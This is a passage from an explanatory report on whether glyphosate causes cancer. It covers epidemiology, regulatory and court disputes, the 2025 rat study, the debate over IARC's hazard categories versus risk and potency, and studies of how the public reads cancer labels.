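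IARC found its positive association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma in case-control studies. The only cohort available in 2015, the Agricultural Health Study of licensed pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina, showed no clear association. EFSA's experts gave more weight to the cohort. The commentary answered that the cohort analysis had included only 92 cases, compared with 650 in a pooled set of American case-control studies, and that half of the participants had been followed for less than 6.7 years. A cancer may take longer than that to develop.

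The cohort's researchers published an update in 2018 that largely answered both objections. It covered 54,251 applicators and 575 cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The heaviest users had a slightly lower rate of the disease than people who had never used glyphosate, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Some doubts remain because more than a third of the applicators had not answered a later questionnaire. The researchers had to estimate their recent use, and errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect. Also, about 83% of the applicators had used glyphosate, which left few non-users for comparison.

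Other researchers have combined studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers* (2016), which Monsanto funded, compared people who had ever used glyphosate with people who had not. *Exposure to Glyphosate-Based Herbicides and Risk for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* (2019) combined the updated cohort with five case-control studies and, where possible, used only the most heavily exposed people, in whom its authors expected any effect to be clearest. Two other 2019 projects pooled individual participants' records instead of published results, one from North American case-control studies and the other from three cohorts of farmers in France, Norway and the United States.

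The table gives each result as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that users developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma as often as the comparison group, and 1.3 means roughly 30% more often. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, chance could readily explain the difference.

| Analysis | Who was compared | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, 2016 | Any use and no use | 1.3 (1.0–1.6) |
| Agricultural Health Study, 2018 | Heaviest quarter of users and non-users | 0.87 (0.64–1.20) |
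| Meta-analysis, 2019 | Heaviest use, where known, and no use | 1.41 (1.13–1.75) |
| Pooled case-control studies, 2019 | Any use and no use, adjusted for other pesticides | 1.13 (0.84–1.51) |
| Three pooled cohorts, 2019 | Any use and no use | 0.95 (0.77–1.18) |

The Agricultural Health Study also contributes to three of the other rows, so the rows are not independent. In the fourth row's studies, the ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.13 after the researchers adjusted for other pesticides. Farmers who spray glyphosate often spray other pesticides too, and this seems to explain much of the association in those studies. But people in the same studies who used glyphosate on more than two days a year still had a ratio of 1.73. The pooled cohorts showed no increase in non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole, but a ratio of 1.36 for its most common subtype.

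The evidence from people is weaker than it looked in 2015. The largest cohort has not confirmed the association, and the case for it now depends more on heavy users and particular subtypes. That does not make IARC's grade of "limited" evidence unreasonable, since the grade means that chance, bias or confounding might explain the evidence.

### EPA's cancer finding in court

A federal appeals court also rejected EPA's hazard finding in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the June 2022 ruling mentioned earlier. The judges found that EPA's evidence and reasoning did not support its conclusion, but they did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

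EPA had written that it could not determine from the available data whether glyphosate was associated with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The judges held that it could not then call glyphosate "not likely" to be carcinogenic. They also criticized EPA for discounting animal tumours in ways that its own cancer guidelines did not support. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against glyphosate, cites these departures as part of the reason for the ruling. Under the guidelines, for example, a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise comparison is enough to reject chance as the explanation.

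These criticisms concern how EPA graded studies of people and animals, so the court too was dealing with hazard identification and not with risk.

### The Ramazzini rat study

The Ramazzini Institute's 2025 rat study avoids EFSA's main objection to the mouse tumours. Its highest dose was 50 mg per kg a day, about a hundredth of the top dose in the 1983 experiment, and its lowest was 0.5 mg, the EU's acceptable daily intake. The study used more than 1,000 rats, according to EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers*. Some received pure glyphosate, and others received one of two commercial products. Exposure began before birth, through the mothers' drinking water, and continued for two years. EHN's *Glyphosate exposure at low doses linked to leukemia and multiple tumors* reports that leukaemia appeared early and was more frequent in treated rats than in the controls.

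Germany's BfR was sceptical from the start. Its *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (2025) called for a detailed analysis and concluded that the study's design made the results hard to compare with those of earlier long-term experiments, so the study did not refute the earlier results. BfR asked for the raw data. The European Commission had already asked ECHA and EFSA to examine the study, and the agencies had the raw data by October 2025.

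In December they questioned the researchers in person. The minutes and the written answers, in EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026), give an unusually close view of how assessors judge an experiment. Several of the questions concerned matters that could have affected the result:

- The pathologists who first read the slides knew which rats had received glyphosate. The institute replied that the US National Toxicology Program recommends this, because pathologists need to compare treated animals with controls. An outside pathologist later reviewed 73 tumours without knowing the groups. She was a former employee of the institute, which said it knew of no conflict of interest.
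- The researchers diagnosed leukaemia only from the appearance of the organs and tissues. They did not examine blood or bone marrow smears, which can help to distinguish leukaemia from inflammation or lymphoma. The institute considered the appearance sufficient.
- The rats on the middle dose lived in a different room from the controls, so their surroundings might have differed too.
- The published paper relied almost entirely on trend tests, and the agencies asked for the results of all the other tests. The institute answered that it had reported every significant positive result. That does not reveal how many comparisons were negative.

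The agencies also observed that most of the increases were marginal and that some occurred only at the lowest dose. The researchers replied that small doses should be expected to produce small effects. This is reasonable, but small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance.

The liver cancers illustrate the problem. The researchers stressed that several groups of treated males had more than one case of a cancer that is rare in these rats. They described ten cases across all the treated groups and one among the controls. But there were nine treated groups and only one control group, so the rates were almost the same. The researchers also pointed out that five of the ten treated rats with the cancer died of it before they were 94 weeks old, while the control rat with the cancer survived to the end of the experiment, but one control rat is too few to support much of a comparison.

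The leukaemia finding is more troubling. Three control rats died at about 50 weeks, and none showed signs of leukaemia. If the diagnoses in the treated rats are right, early deaths from leukaemia at doses this low would be important evidence of a hazard.

The 2022 opinion of ECHA's committee began with a proposal from France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to ECHA's *Opinion of the Committee for Risk Assessment* (2022). On 8 September 2026 the committee kept that opinion and promised a full explanation within a few months, as Henderson reported. The explanation will matter more than the decision, because it should show whether the committee doubted the leukaemia diagnoses or accepted them but found that earlier experiments outweighed them.

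### A retraction and three reviews

In December 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted one of the most cited papers on glyphosate's safety. Williams, Kroes and Munro had concluded in 2000 that the weedkiller posed no health risk to people. Center for Biological Diversity's *Journal Retracts Key Paper Claiming Glyphosate Not Linked to Cancer* (2025) reports that the paper relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies. According to Food Safety Magazine, the retraction notice cites emails suggesting that Monsanto employees helped write the paper without acknowledgement, and that the company may have made undisclosed payments to its authors.

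The retraction is a good reason to distrust safety claims that rest on that paper, but it has less effect on the dispute about hazard. Williams, Kroes and Munro reviewed experiments and ran none themselves, so the mouse and rat data are unchanged, and both IARC's supporters and EFSA have examined those data separately.

The three reviews of November 2026 began with a request from the US health department in late 2025, according to NIEHS, the environmental health institute that wrote them. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long argued that glyphosate is dangerous, and critics have treated the reviews as political. The reviews are worded more cautiously than either the campaigners or the critics suggest. In the passages that Health Nerd quotes, the institute's scientists conclude that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not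 appear in every study. They add that the human studies, though positive overall, differed on which types of lymphoma were involved, so chance "cannot be reasonably ruled out".

Health Nerd takes this to mean that the association could be due to chance, and therefore that the reviewers agree with the regulators. His best argument is that the two human studies the reviewers rated most highly, the Agricultural Health Study and a pooled analysis called InterLymph, show no link. But a positive association that chance might explain is very close to IARC's definition of limited evidence, so the same sentence could support IARC. His objection that the rats in the 2025 study received far more glyphosate than people do is about risk and does not count against the hazard.

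The reviewers could have settled which reading was right, but they didn't. Bucher, Urich and colleagues (2026) planned to grade the strength of the animal evidence, and Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026) planned to do the same for the human evidence, in separate protocols both titled *Glyphosate Systematic Review Protocol*. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the team dropped this step when it decided to write journal articles instead. The reviews therefore give no equivalent of "limited" or "sufficient".

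Others have supplied the missing grades. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, quotes the public health researcher Cynthia Curl as saying that the reviews essentially showed "sufficient carcinogenicity in animals and probable evidence in humans". Her judgement of the evidence may be fair, but the institute did not make it.

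EPA must now weigh all this in a new assessment of glyphosate. On 25 August 2026 it released a list of the published health research it had found and asked for comments. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reports that the comment period ran until late November. *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (Aidala, 2026) reports that EPA announced a formal agreement with the health department on 22 September. Besides cancer, the assessment will cover genetic damage and harm to reproduction and development. It will consider exposure through food and also exposure at work, which Benbrook had accused EPA of neglecting.

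An EPA spokesman told the Post that the agency would evaluate the institute's work as it does every study. On 5 December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided over whether glyphosate causes cancer at all.

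## Whether hazard categories should exist without a measure of risk

Even if scientists agreed that glyphosate can cause cancer, some toxicologists would still object to its label. They think agencies should not use cancer categories that leave out how much harm each substance does. *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* (Boobis, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) makes the fullest case for this view, against both the EU's scheme and IARC's.

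### The case against the categories

In the mid-twentieth century, many scientists believed that only a few industrial chemicals caused a large share of cancers. If researchers could identify these carcinogens, industry could replace them. Potency did not matter to this plan because the aim was to eliminate every carcinogen.

According to Boobis and colleagues, animal tests undermined the plan. Researchers gave rodents the highest doses the animals could tolerate, to avoid missing weak carcinogens, and about half of the chemicals they tested caused tumours. About 60% of medicines also did, including statins. Some of these tumours arise only at very high doses, and others through mechanisms that people lack, such as one that causes kidney tumours in male rats. Boobis and colleagues want assessors to find out how a substance causes tumours and whether it has a safe dose before anyone acts on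 the finding.

This argument counts more against the EU's scheme than against IARC's. Evidence of tumours in animals alone ordinarily puts an agent no higher than Group 2B under IARC's rules, but it can put the agent in Category 1B under the EU's. EU law generally bars pesticides in that category. Such a bar is a cut-off rule, a law that attaches a ban or duty to a hazard category without first requiring a full risk assessment.

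The complaint about potency applies to both schemes. Boobis and colleagues point out that two chemicals in the same category can differ by seven orders of magnitude in the dose that causes cancer. Their best-known example is processed meat, which shares Group 1 with mustard gas. They ask whether people should avoid the two equally. They blame such categories for health scares, the loss of useful products and wasted research. They also warn that people will stop taking the top category seriously if it contains too many minor dangers.

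One of the ten authors worked for Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer, and several were consultants. But three had served on JMPR, two had served on IARC panels and four had retired from EPA. The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, has a more obvious interest, because its mission is to promote the industry's products and a cancer label can reduce its members' sales. The council complains in *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* that an IARC classification sets off policy and commercial decisions around the world even when the risk is infinitesimal.

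One of the council's examples weakens its case. IARC classified very hot drinks, above 65 °C, as probably carcinogenic, but found coffee "not classifiable". People can see from the temperature limit which exposure is hazardous, so a hazard label can include something like a dose when the evidence allows it.

### Processed meat and tobacco

The usual example of the problem is that processed meat and tobacco smoking are both in Group 1. The table combines figures from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* and IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat* (2015).

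| Agent | IARC group | Size of effect | Estimated cancer deaths a year worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco smoking | 1 | About 20 times the risk of lung cancer | About 1 million |
| Processed meat | 1 | 18% more colorectal cancer for each 50 g eaten daily | About 34,000 |
| Red meat | 2A | Not established | About 50,000, if it causes cancer at all |

The two effects are easier to compare as absolute risks. Suppose a non-smoker has a 1% lifetime chance of lung cancer, and someone who eats no processed meat has a 5% lifetime chance of colorectal cancer. Smoking would raise the chance of lung cancer to about 20%, while eating 50 g of processed meat a day would raise the chance of colorectal cancer to 5.9%.

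IARC's groups do not rank hazards by how dangerous they are. Red meat may kill more people than processed meat, but it is in a weaker category because the evidence that it causes cancer is less certain.

A ranking by potency would mislead people too. Mustard gas is far more potent than processed meat, but processed meat almost certainly causes more cancer deaths because so few people encounter mustard gas. Kurt Straif, then head of the Monographs programme, made a similar point in a notice carried by UICC, an international federation of cancer organizations. He said the risk to any one person from processed meat "remains small", but the total effect matters because so many people eat it.

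IARC itself published the death estimates with the classification in October 2015, so the public could find out how large the effect was, though not from the category alone. Cancer Research UK, in a passage that Boobis and colleagues quote, compares IARC's method to a list of things that cause accidents, which would have to include both banana skins and cars. Such a list would be accurate but a poor guide to what to worry about.

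### Why IARC names hazards when the risk looks low

Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, defended the programme a week before the glyphosate meeting began. There were more than a hundred of them, and many had served on working groups. They were mainly answering the charge that IARC is biased towards finding carcinogens. Of the 970 agents IARC had evaluated, only 19% were in Group 1 or Group 2A, and about half were not classifiable. The share in those two groups has since risen to 22%, according to the counts in Quillette's *How a UN Agency Misled the World on Cancer Risk* (2026), an article hostile to IARC.

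These numbers need careful interpretation because IARC chooses agents that people already suspect of causing cancer. They also do not rebut the objection from Boobis and colleagues, which would hold even if every classification were correct. Pearce and colleagues themselves accept that hazard identification does not predict the size of a risk. Samet, Chiu and colleagues, in *The IARC Monographs*, present the 2019 rules as a modern and transparent way to combine evidence. This too defends how IARC judges evidence, but not its decision to leave potency out of the categories.

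The Preamble gives a more direct defence of naming hazards even when the risk is low, which is that exposure may be widespread or unknown. Processed meat shows why widespread exposure matters. When nobody has measured people's exposure, assessors cannot calculate their risk, but they can still warn that the substance may be dangerous.

Exposure can also change, although the Preamble does not give this as a reason. The first large international study of mobile phones and cancer could test only the early generations of phones, over the first ten to twelve years of use. An estimate of risk from those phones may not hold for later ones, but a finding that radio waves from phones can cause cancer would still be useful.

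All of this is a reason to name hazards early, but not a reason to leave potency out of the category when assessors know it. An earlier version of IARC's Preamble even allowed a separate working group to publish an analysis of dose and response after a monograph.

IARC's statement that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action" seems to conflict with the claim that a hazard label is not a judgment about risk. The two are compatible if the action is a risk assessment, just as a doctor can order a scan without believing that the patient is ill. But in a briefing for its governing bodies, IARC (2018) gave bans on asbestos as an example of acting directly on a hazard, and applied the principle to Groups 1, 2A and 2B alike. A government that bans something solely because of its category is treating the label as a judgment about risk.

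Asbestos is a poor example of acting on a hazard alone, since governments that banned it knew it had killed many workers and so had good evidence about the size of the effect. Group 2B now contains more than 300 agents, and governments have no such evidence for many of them. The principle is reasonable if "some action" usually means finding out more, but much harder to defend if it means a ban.

### How the words cause error

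Part of the trouble is that people confuse the words "hazard" and "risk". In *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* (2017), Saracci, an epidemiologist affiliated with IARC, calls this a "lexical mix-up" and says that, in his experience, it affects scientists as well as the public. He gives "hazard" one meaning, an exposure that can harm health. "Risk" can mean the probability of any event, good or bad, or the probability of a particular harm. It is also used loosely to mean a hazard, as in "fast driving is a risk". The sentence "glyphosate is a cancer risk" could therefore mean that glyphosate can cause cancer or that it is likely to. Until 2019, IARC itself used "risks" in the title of its Monographs series, which identifies hazards.

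Saracci defines a hazard as an agent that carries more than zero risk in at least some circumstances. Because this definition depends on risk, clearer words would not remove the problem.

If a substance is harmless below a certain dose, it is a hazard only above that dose, and a label that gives no dose is incomplete. Boobis and colleagues think that many substances that cause tumours in rodents have such a threshold.

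Saracci accepts that individuals may have thresholds but doubts that it is safe to assume one for a whole population. If a new substance acts partly through the same biological mechanism as existing causes of cancer, some people are already past the point at which harm begins, so even a small extra dose will add some cases. He finds this more plausible than the alternative but presents it as an assumption. Whether it holds for glyphosate depends partly on whether glyphosate damages DNA, and the agencies disagree about that.

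### Abolish the categories

The most drastic remedy is to abolish IARC's categories or the agency itself. Logomasini (2020), in *End NIH Grants to IARC*, endorses the view that IARC "needs to be significantly reformed or abolished". She works for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US free-market think tank. Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who directs the Center for Truth in Science, argued that the Monographs are redundant because other bodies now produce good reviews of the evidence, and complained that the classifications generate lawsuits (summarized in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

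Schachtman's argument is strongest for pesticides, which regulators must assess anyway, and weaker for viruses, night shifts or air pollution, for which no company has to seek approval. According to Pearce and colleagues, IARC is often the first to evaluate a new threat. Even for pesticides, abolishing IARC's categories would remove a public second opinion, which can be useful, since a court set aside EPA's own finding on glyphosate in 2022. The EU would also still have its own hazard categories, with bans attached.

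Boobis and colleagues take a more moderate position. They accept that hazard categories could serve as an early warning if assessors worked quickly and treated the result as preliminary. Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* describes their exchange with IARC staff, who answered them in 2017. Boobis and colleagues responded that IARC's scheme may have some value for poorly tested chemicals and lifestyle factors, but that the agency should leave alone "data-rich compounds that require regulatory approval". Food Packaging Forum points out that they did not say who should decide which compounds are data-rich.

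This compromise would have kept IARC from classifying glyphosate but still let it classify processed meat, which is a lifestyle factor and their leading example of what is wrong with the categories.

### Add potency

Several of the same scientists later proposed a different scheme. In *The codification of hazard and its impact*, Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) distinguish three ways to describe a hazard. A yes-or-no scheme separates hazardous chemicals from the rest, a banded scheme sorts them by the severity of the harm or the dose that causes it, and a full assessment gives each chemical a safe level of exposure. Doe and colleagues count IARC's scheme as yes-or-no because its groups rank only the strength of the evidence, and they recommend replacing such schemes with bands. *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* sets out three bands for cancer, based on potency and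 the way a substance causes tumours.

The EU already has bands of this kind but uses them only to set concentration limits for mixtures. They depend on the T25, the daily dose that would give tumours to an extra 25% of animals over a lifetime. A carcinogen has high potency if its T25 is below 1 mg per kg of body weight, medium potency between 1 and 100 mg, and low potency above 100 mg.

The mouse experiment behind California's limit for glyphosate gives a rough idea of where glyphosate would fall. At 1,000 mg per kg a day, 8% of the male mice developed haemangiosarcoma, and none of the controls did. If tumours rise in proportion to dose, the T25 is:

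1,000 × 25 ÷ 8 = 3,125 mg per kg a day

That is about 31 times the boundary for low potency. A label such as "probably carcinogenic, low potency" would have been much less alarming than IARC's. But it would not have ended the dispute, because EU regulators do not accept that glyphosate caused those tumours. The EU's method also moves a substance towards a higher potency band if it damages DNA, so the agencies might have disagreed about the band too.

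Potency bands would leave out agents that lack good dose data. If assessors combined potency and evidence in a single category, readers could no longer tell a weak carcinogen from a doubtful one. Rating potency and evidence separately would avoid this confusion but make the label more complicated.

*Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances* opposes using potency to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones, partly because the EU identifies carcinogens without it. Consistency is a reason to treat the two kinds of hazard alike, but it does not show that the rule for carcinogens is right.

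Potency would be worth reporting even if no carcinogen had a safe dose. California assumes that neither glyphosate nor the dioxin TCDD has one, yet it estimates that their potencies differ by a factor of 220 million. Doe and colleagues weaken their own case when they wrongly argue that a yes-or-no scheme would be justified if no exposure were free of harm, because all hazardous chemicals would then count as equally hazardous.

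### Publish hazard and risk together

IARC has considered doing more to assess risk. According to IARC (2014), it convened advisers in November 2013 to discuss whether working groups should evaluate existing risk estimates, review the burden of disease or analyse how response varies with exposure. Under the 2019 Preamble, however, the programme does not review other health agencies' risk estimates.

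IARC and WHO have instead tried to coordinate their work. In 2017 WHO's member states asked for better coordination between hazard and risk assessments. IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) assigns hazard identification to IARC and full risk analysis to WHO headquarters, and calls for the two to cooperate closely in communicating the results.

If IARC had to wait for a risk assessment before publishing, its classifications would be delayed. In September 2026, almost eleven years after IARC classified processed meat, WHO was still preparing its recommendations on how much of it to eat, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026). A risk figure also applies only to the people and exposures it covers, and other people might think it applies to them. Farm workers, for example, might think JMPR's conclusion about food covers their exposure at work.

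IARC could avoid most of these losses by publishing a hazard finding immediately, along with any available estimates of the effect's size and a list of unmeasured exposures. It came close to this with processed meat. The weakness is that people could still repeat the category without the figures.

### Who bears the burden when exposure is unknown

The two sides have less to argue about when assessors know the exposure, as they do for glyphosate residues in food. Cases where nobody has measured exposure are harder, because none of the remedies can provide that measurement.

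Boobis and colleagues want a full risk assessment before governments restrict a substance. Dana Loomis and other IARC staff called this "a political stance, not a scientific one" in their reply. They were right, but the view that a hazard should trigger action is no more scientific. According to Food Packaging Forum, the campaign group ChemSec, which favours hazard-based rules, argues that companies can use demands for more data to postpone decisions. Schachtman, whom Quillette quotes, criticises the other side, writing that people rarely invoke precaution "with candid acknowledgments of ignorance".

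Saracci gives an example in which two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence of hazard because they start with different presumptions. Three good studies all suggest that a new chemical causes cancer. Past experience shows that such a result occurs for 80% of carcinogens and 10% of harmless chemicals, so it multiplies the odds that the chemical is a carcinogen by eight. John presumes chemicals harmless, so he starts with odds of 19 to 1 against and ends at a little over 2 to 1 against. Jane starts at 4 to 1 against, because about a fifth of the agents IARC examines turn out to be carcinogens or probable carcinogens, and ends at 2 to 1 in favour.

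More studies would eventually lead John and Jane to agree. But where nobody has measured exposure, no data can correct either presumption, and governments must still choose. As Saracci says of public health, leaving things to their course "is itself an action". Waiting for a risk assessment harms the people exposed if the substance proves dangerous, while acting on the hazard alone harms its makers and users if it proves harmless.

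## Whether people read a hazard label as a statement of risk

Boobis and colleagues blame hazard categories for health scares, and the usual explanation of the glyphosate dispute also assumes that the public took a hazard for a risk. Researchers have tested that assumption, mostly with IARC's label for mobile phones, and have found a good deal of confusion. But people can go wrong in at least three ways:

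- They can take strength of evidence for potency, and so think that a Group 2A agent must be more dangerous than a Group 2B one.
- They can ignore dose, and think that anything able to cause cancer is dangerous in any amount.
- They can take a finding for advice, as if IARC had told them to stop using the product.

Someone who makes one of these errors need not make the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

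### News reports in March 2015

In an Associated Press article of 20 March 2015, *Popular weed killer deemed probable carcinogen by UN*, Cheng (2015) wrote that IARC has "four levels of risks" and put glyphosate in the "same category of risk" as anabolic steroids and shift work. IARC then had five groups, which ranked evidence rather than risk. Cheng got four by merging "probable" and "possible" carcinogens, so her readers could not see that IARC had found stronger evidence against glyphosate than against two of the other pesticides it evaluated that month.

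Cheng did better on exposure. She reported that the risks came mostly from exposure at work, and quoted Kathryn Guyton of IARC, who did not think home use was "the issue". But she also wrote that use by home gardeners "is not considered a risk", which no hazard classification can establish. NPR's reporter, whose article Alabama Public Radio carried, had a few more days and Aaron Blair's explanation to work from. He correctly distinguished hazard from risk, and he included gardeners and children who play on treated lawns among the people who might face a risk. The two reporters gave gardeners opposite impressions, and neither could have learned from IARC's finding whether gardeners were at risk.

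Two articles are too few to show how often journalists made mistakes, but they suggest that the choice of word matters less than one might expect. Cheng used "risk" wrongly, but anyone who finished the article learned that farm workers had more reason for concern than gardeners.

### Taking evidence for danger

People can explain IARC's categories correctly and still confuse strength of evidence with potency, which makes the confusion easy to miss. Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer*, an explainer reprinted from Nature, describes the groups as a scale of decreasing certainty, but a few sentences later it calls Group 2B the "less dangerous" level.

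That slip came in a reply to Monsanto, which had pointed out that IARC also had coffee, mobile phones and aloe vera extract in "Category 2". The comparison is reassuring only if agents in the same category are equally dangerous. The writer accepted that premise by answering that most of those items were in 2B while glyphosate was in 2A. A better answer would have been that neither category indicates how dangerous an agent is.

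Journalists had used such comparisons both to play up and to play down the danger when IARC classified radio waves from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about statistics, pointed out that newspapers could make phones sound dangerous by correctly naming exhaust fumes and DDT as other members of the category, or harmless by naming coffee and talcum powder, which were also in it.

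Microwave News' *Public Perceptions of the IARC "2B" Warning* (2011) reports an analysis of 19,000 Twitter and Facebook posts from the first days after the phone label, of which 46% expressed concern, 32% were jokes and 22% were sceptical. These figures do not measure misunderstanding, since people could be concerned or sceptical whether or not they understood the label. Researchers later tested understanding directly in an online survey about IARC's press release. Participants mostly misunderstood both how likely it was that phones cause cancer and how large an increase in risk the release described, and they greatly overestimated the possible danger.

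Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, tested whether people worry less when the evidence is weaker. They gave 109 German students a short text about phone radiation and headaches. Some read that the radiation can cause headaches, and others that it is likely to but that nobody has proved it. Half of each group also read an explanation, which for the second group described gaps in scientists' knowledge. The students then gave ratings from 1 to 7:

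| Average rating | Harm proved | Harm proved, with explanation | Harm "likely" | Harm "likely", with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 3.55 | 4.14 | 3.38 | 3.77 |
| Clarity of the information | 5.85 | 5.92 | 4.65 | 4.66 |
| Doubts about the experts' competence | 4.37 | 3.55 | 4.84 | 5.03 |

The students who read "likely" rated the risk slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found the information less clear and had more doubts about the experts. Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that lay people may not distinguish likely effects from confirmed ones. If so, a cautious word such as "probably" makes the assessors somewhat less credible without making people less worried.

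The experiment was too small to establish that. With about 55 students on each side and ratings this scattered, it would probably have missed a real difference of half a point. The students were also well educated and were judging headaches, and Wiedemann and colleagues say that a text about brain cancer might have produced other results.

Lay people may have little use for information about the strength of evidence, which IARC uses to classify agents. In focus groups on how to present risk assessments, officials who manage risks wanted to know how good the evidence was, while members of the public found this less relevant.

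### Ignoring the dose

Toxicologists often complain that the public forgets the dose. *Addressing Chemophobia* (Saleh, Bearth and Siegrist, 2020) cites earlier research in which people who feared chemicals tended to believe that chemicals were harmful at any concentration. Such fear is common. Technology Networks' *Chemical-free World Wanted by Nearly 40% Of Europeans* describes a survey of 5,631 people in Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. About 30% said that chemicals scared them, and about 40% wanted to live in a world without chemical substances.

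Saleh and colleagues think that most people take "chemicals" to mean synthetic ones. Taken literally, that wish would be absurd, since water is a chemical substance, but wanting fewer synthetic chemicals is not an error about dose. The survey's figures are better evidence that people who see a label on a synthetic weedkiller will already be inclined to think it dangerous than that they misunderstand dose.

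Germany's BfR observes in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk* that people usually regard the mere presence of a substance in food as a problem. People understand that a tiger is less of a danger in a zoo because they can see the bars, but they cannot see how much residue is in their food or how much would be harmful.

When people learn the size of a risk, they seem to take it into account. In *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for EFSA, Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021) report that people are not seriously concerned about an annual risk of one in a million, while most find an annual risk of death of one in a thousand unacceptable. Spread over 70 years, the lifetime cancer risk calculated earlier for the highly exposed children in Cyprus is roughly one in 27 million a year. Many parents would probably accept that risk if they knew the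 figure, but they cannot work it out from the words "probably carcinogenic to humans".

Someone who reads that a substance probably causes cancer, and doesn't know how much of it is harmful, has some reason to avoid it altogether. So some of people's apparent ignorance about dose may be a reasonable response to a label that doesn't mention it.

### Taking a finding for advice

After IARC classified processed meat, a WHO spokesman had to explain that the ruling did not mean people should stop eating meat, according to Reuters' *How the World Health Organization's cancer agency confuses consumers* (2016). The same article quotes the statistician Bob Tarone, a critic of IARC, as saying that the public understands the agency's methods poorly. Neither man said how many people had misunderstood.

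One person who posted on social media about phones, announcing "I'm getting a landline," seems to have taken IARC's classification as advice, but may have known that IARC had given none and decided that a landline was a precaution worth taking. People can give up their phones or their weedkiller without believing that IARC told them to, so their behavior does not show which of them mistakenly believe it did.

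Scientists also blur the line between hazard and risk. Guyton called the glyphosate finding "something for people to be conscious of", and Jane Hoppin, an epidemiologist who spoke to NPR, said it should remind people to be careful with pesticides. These remarks are mild and sensible, but they give advice rather than just identify a hazard. The misreading is also more understandable because IARC itself holds that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action". The evidence that people make this error is weaker than the evidence for the other two.

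### Whether better wording helps

If people misread the hazard label because of its wording, a sentence explaining what IARC does should correct the misreading. Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020), in *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, tested this in an online survey using IARC's press release on phones. One group read the original, a second read it with added text that presented it as a risk assessment, and a third read it with added text that presented it as a hazard identification.

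Fewer readers of the hazard version mistakenly believed that IARC had carried out a risk assessment. The risk version did not increase the number who believed this, probably because many readers of the original already did. But all three groups rated the risk from phones about equally.

Freudenstein and colleagues also compared people by what they believed, regardless of which text they had read. Those who thought IARC had identified a hazard saw less risk in phones and were less convinced that phones increase the risk of cancer. The researchers conclude that it is important for people to understand the distinction between hazard and risk, and that communicators need ways to teach it. This goes a little further than the result allows, because people who are relaxed about phones may be more inclined to believe that IARC found only a hazard, in which case teaching the distinction would not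 calm anyone.

Understanding IARC's work may still lower people's risk ratings, despite the failure of the added text. If the text led an extra fifth of readers to the right view of that work, and each of them then rated the risk one point lower on a seven-point scale, the group's average would fall by only 0.2 points, which a survey could easily miss.

A later experiment tested a different clarification. Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, divided 629 people into three groups. One read an excerpt from IARC's press release, and the others read versions stressing that the possible cancer risk concerned only mobile phones. The clarification made no difference, and all three groups came away seeing more risk in phones, phone masts and even high-voltage power lines, which give off a different kind of field. Because every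 group read about phones and cancer, the experiment cannot separate the effect of IARC's label from the effect of being reminded of the subject. It does show that people may extend a warning to things it does not cover, even when the text states its limits.

Adding numbers may not reassure people either. In another experiment, Wiedemann and colleagues told some students that power lines might cause 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia a year worldwide, and told others that the figure was between 100 and 2,400. The two groups' ratings of risk did not differ significantly, perhaps because the second group paid attention only to the worst case. In a third experiment, some students read that safety limits for phones might not protect against unproven long-term harm. This warning made the text more frightening but did not reduce trust in the limits.

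Teaching people about dose has had more success. Saleh and colleagues showed 448 members of a Swiss online panel one of three videos, each 2 minutes 40 seconds long. One explained basic toxicology, including how a chemical's effect depends on its dose. Another, made by UNESCO, showed how useful chemicals are in daily life, and the third, a control, was about black holes. Only the toxicology video reduced people's fear of chemicals and their preference for natural substitutes, though the UNESCO video did make people feel better about chemicals and see more benefit in them.

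This result is encouraging, but the study did not test a hazard label. The participants, whose average age was 62, answered questions about chemicals in general, in the same sitting as the video. We don't know whether they would have read a headline about glyphosate more calmly a month later. A government also cannot easily get people to watch a video before they see the news.

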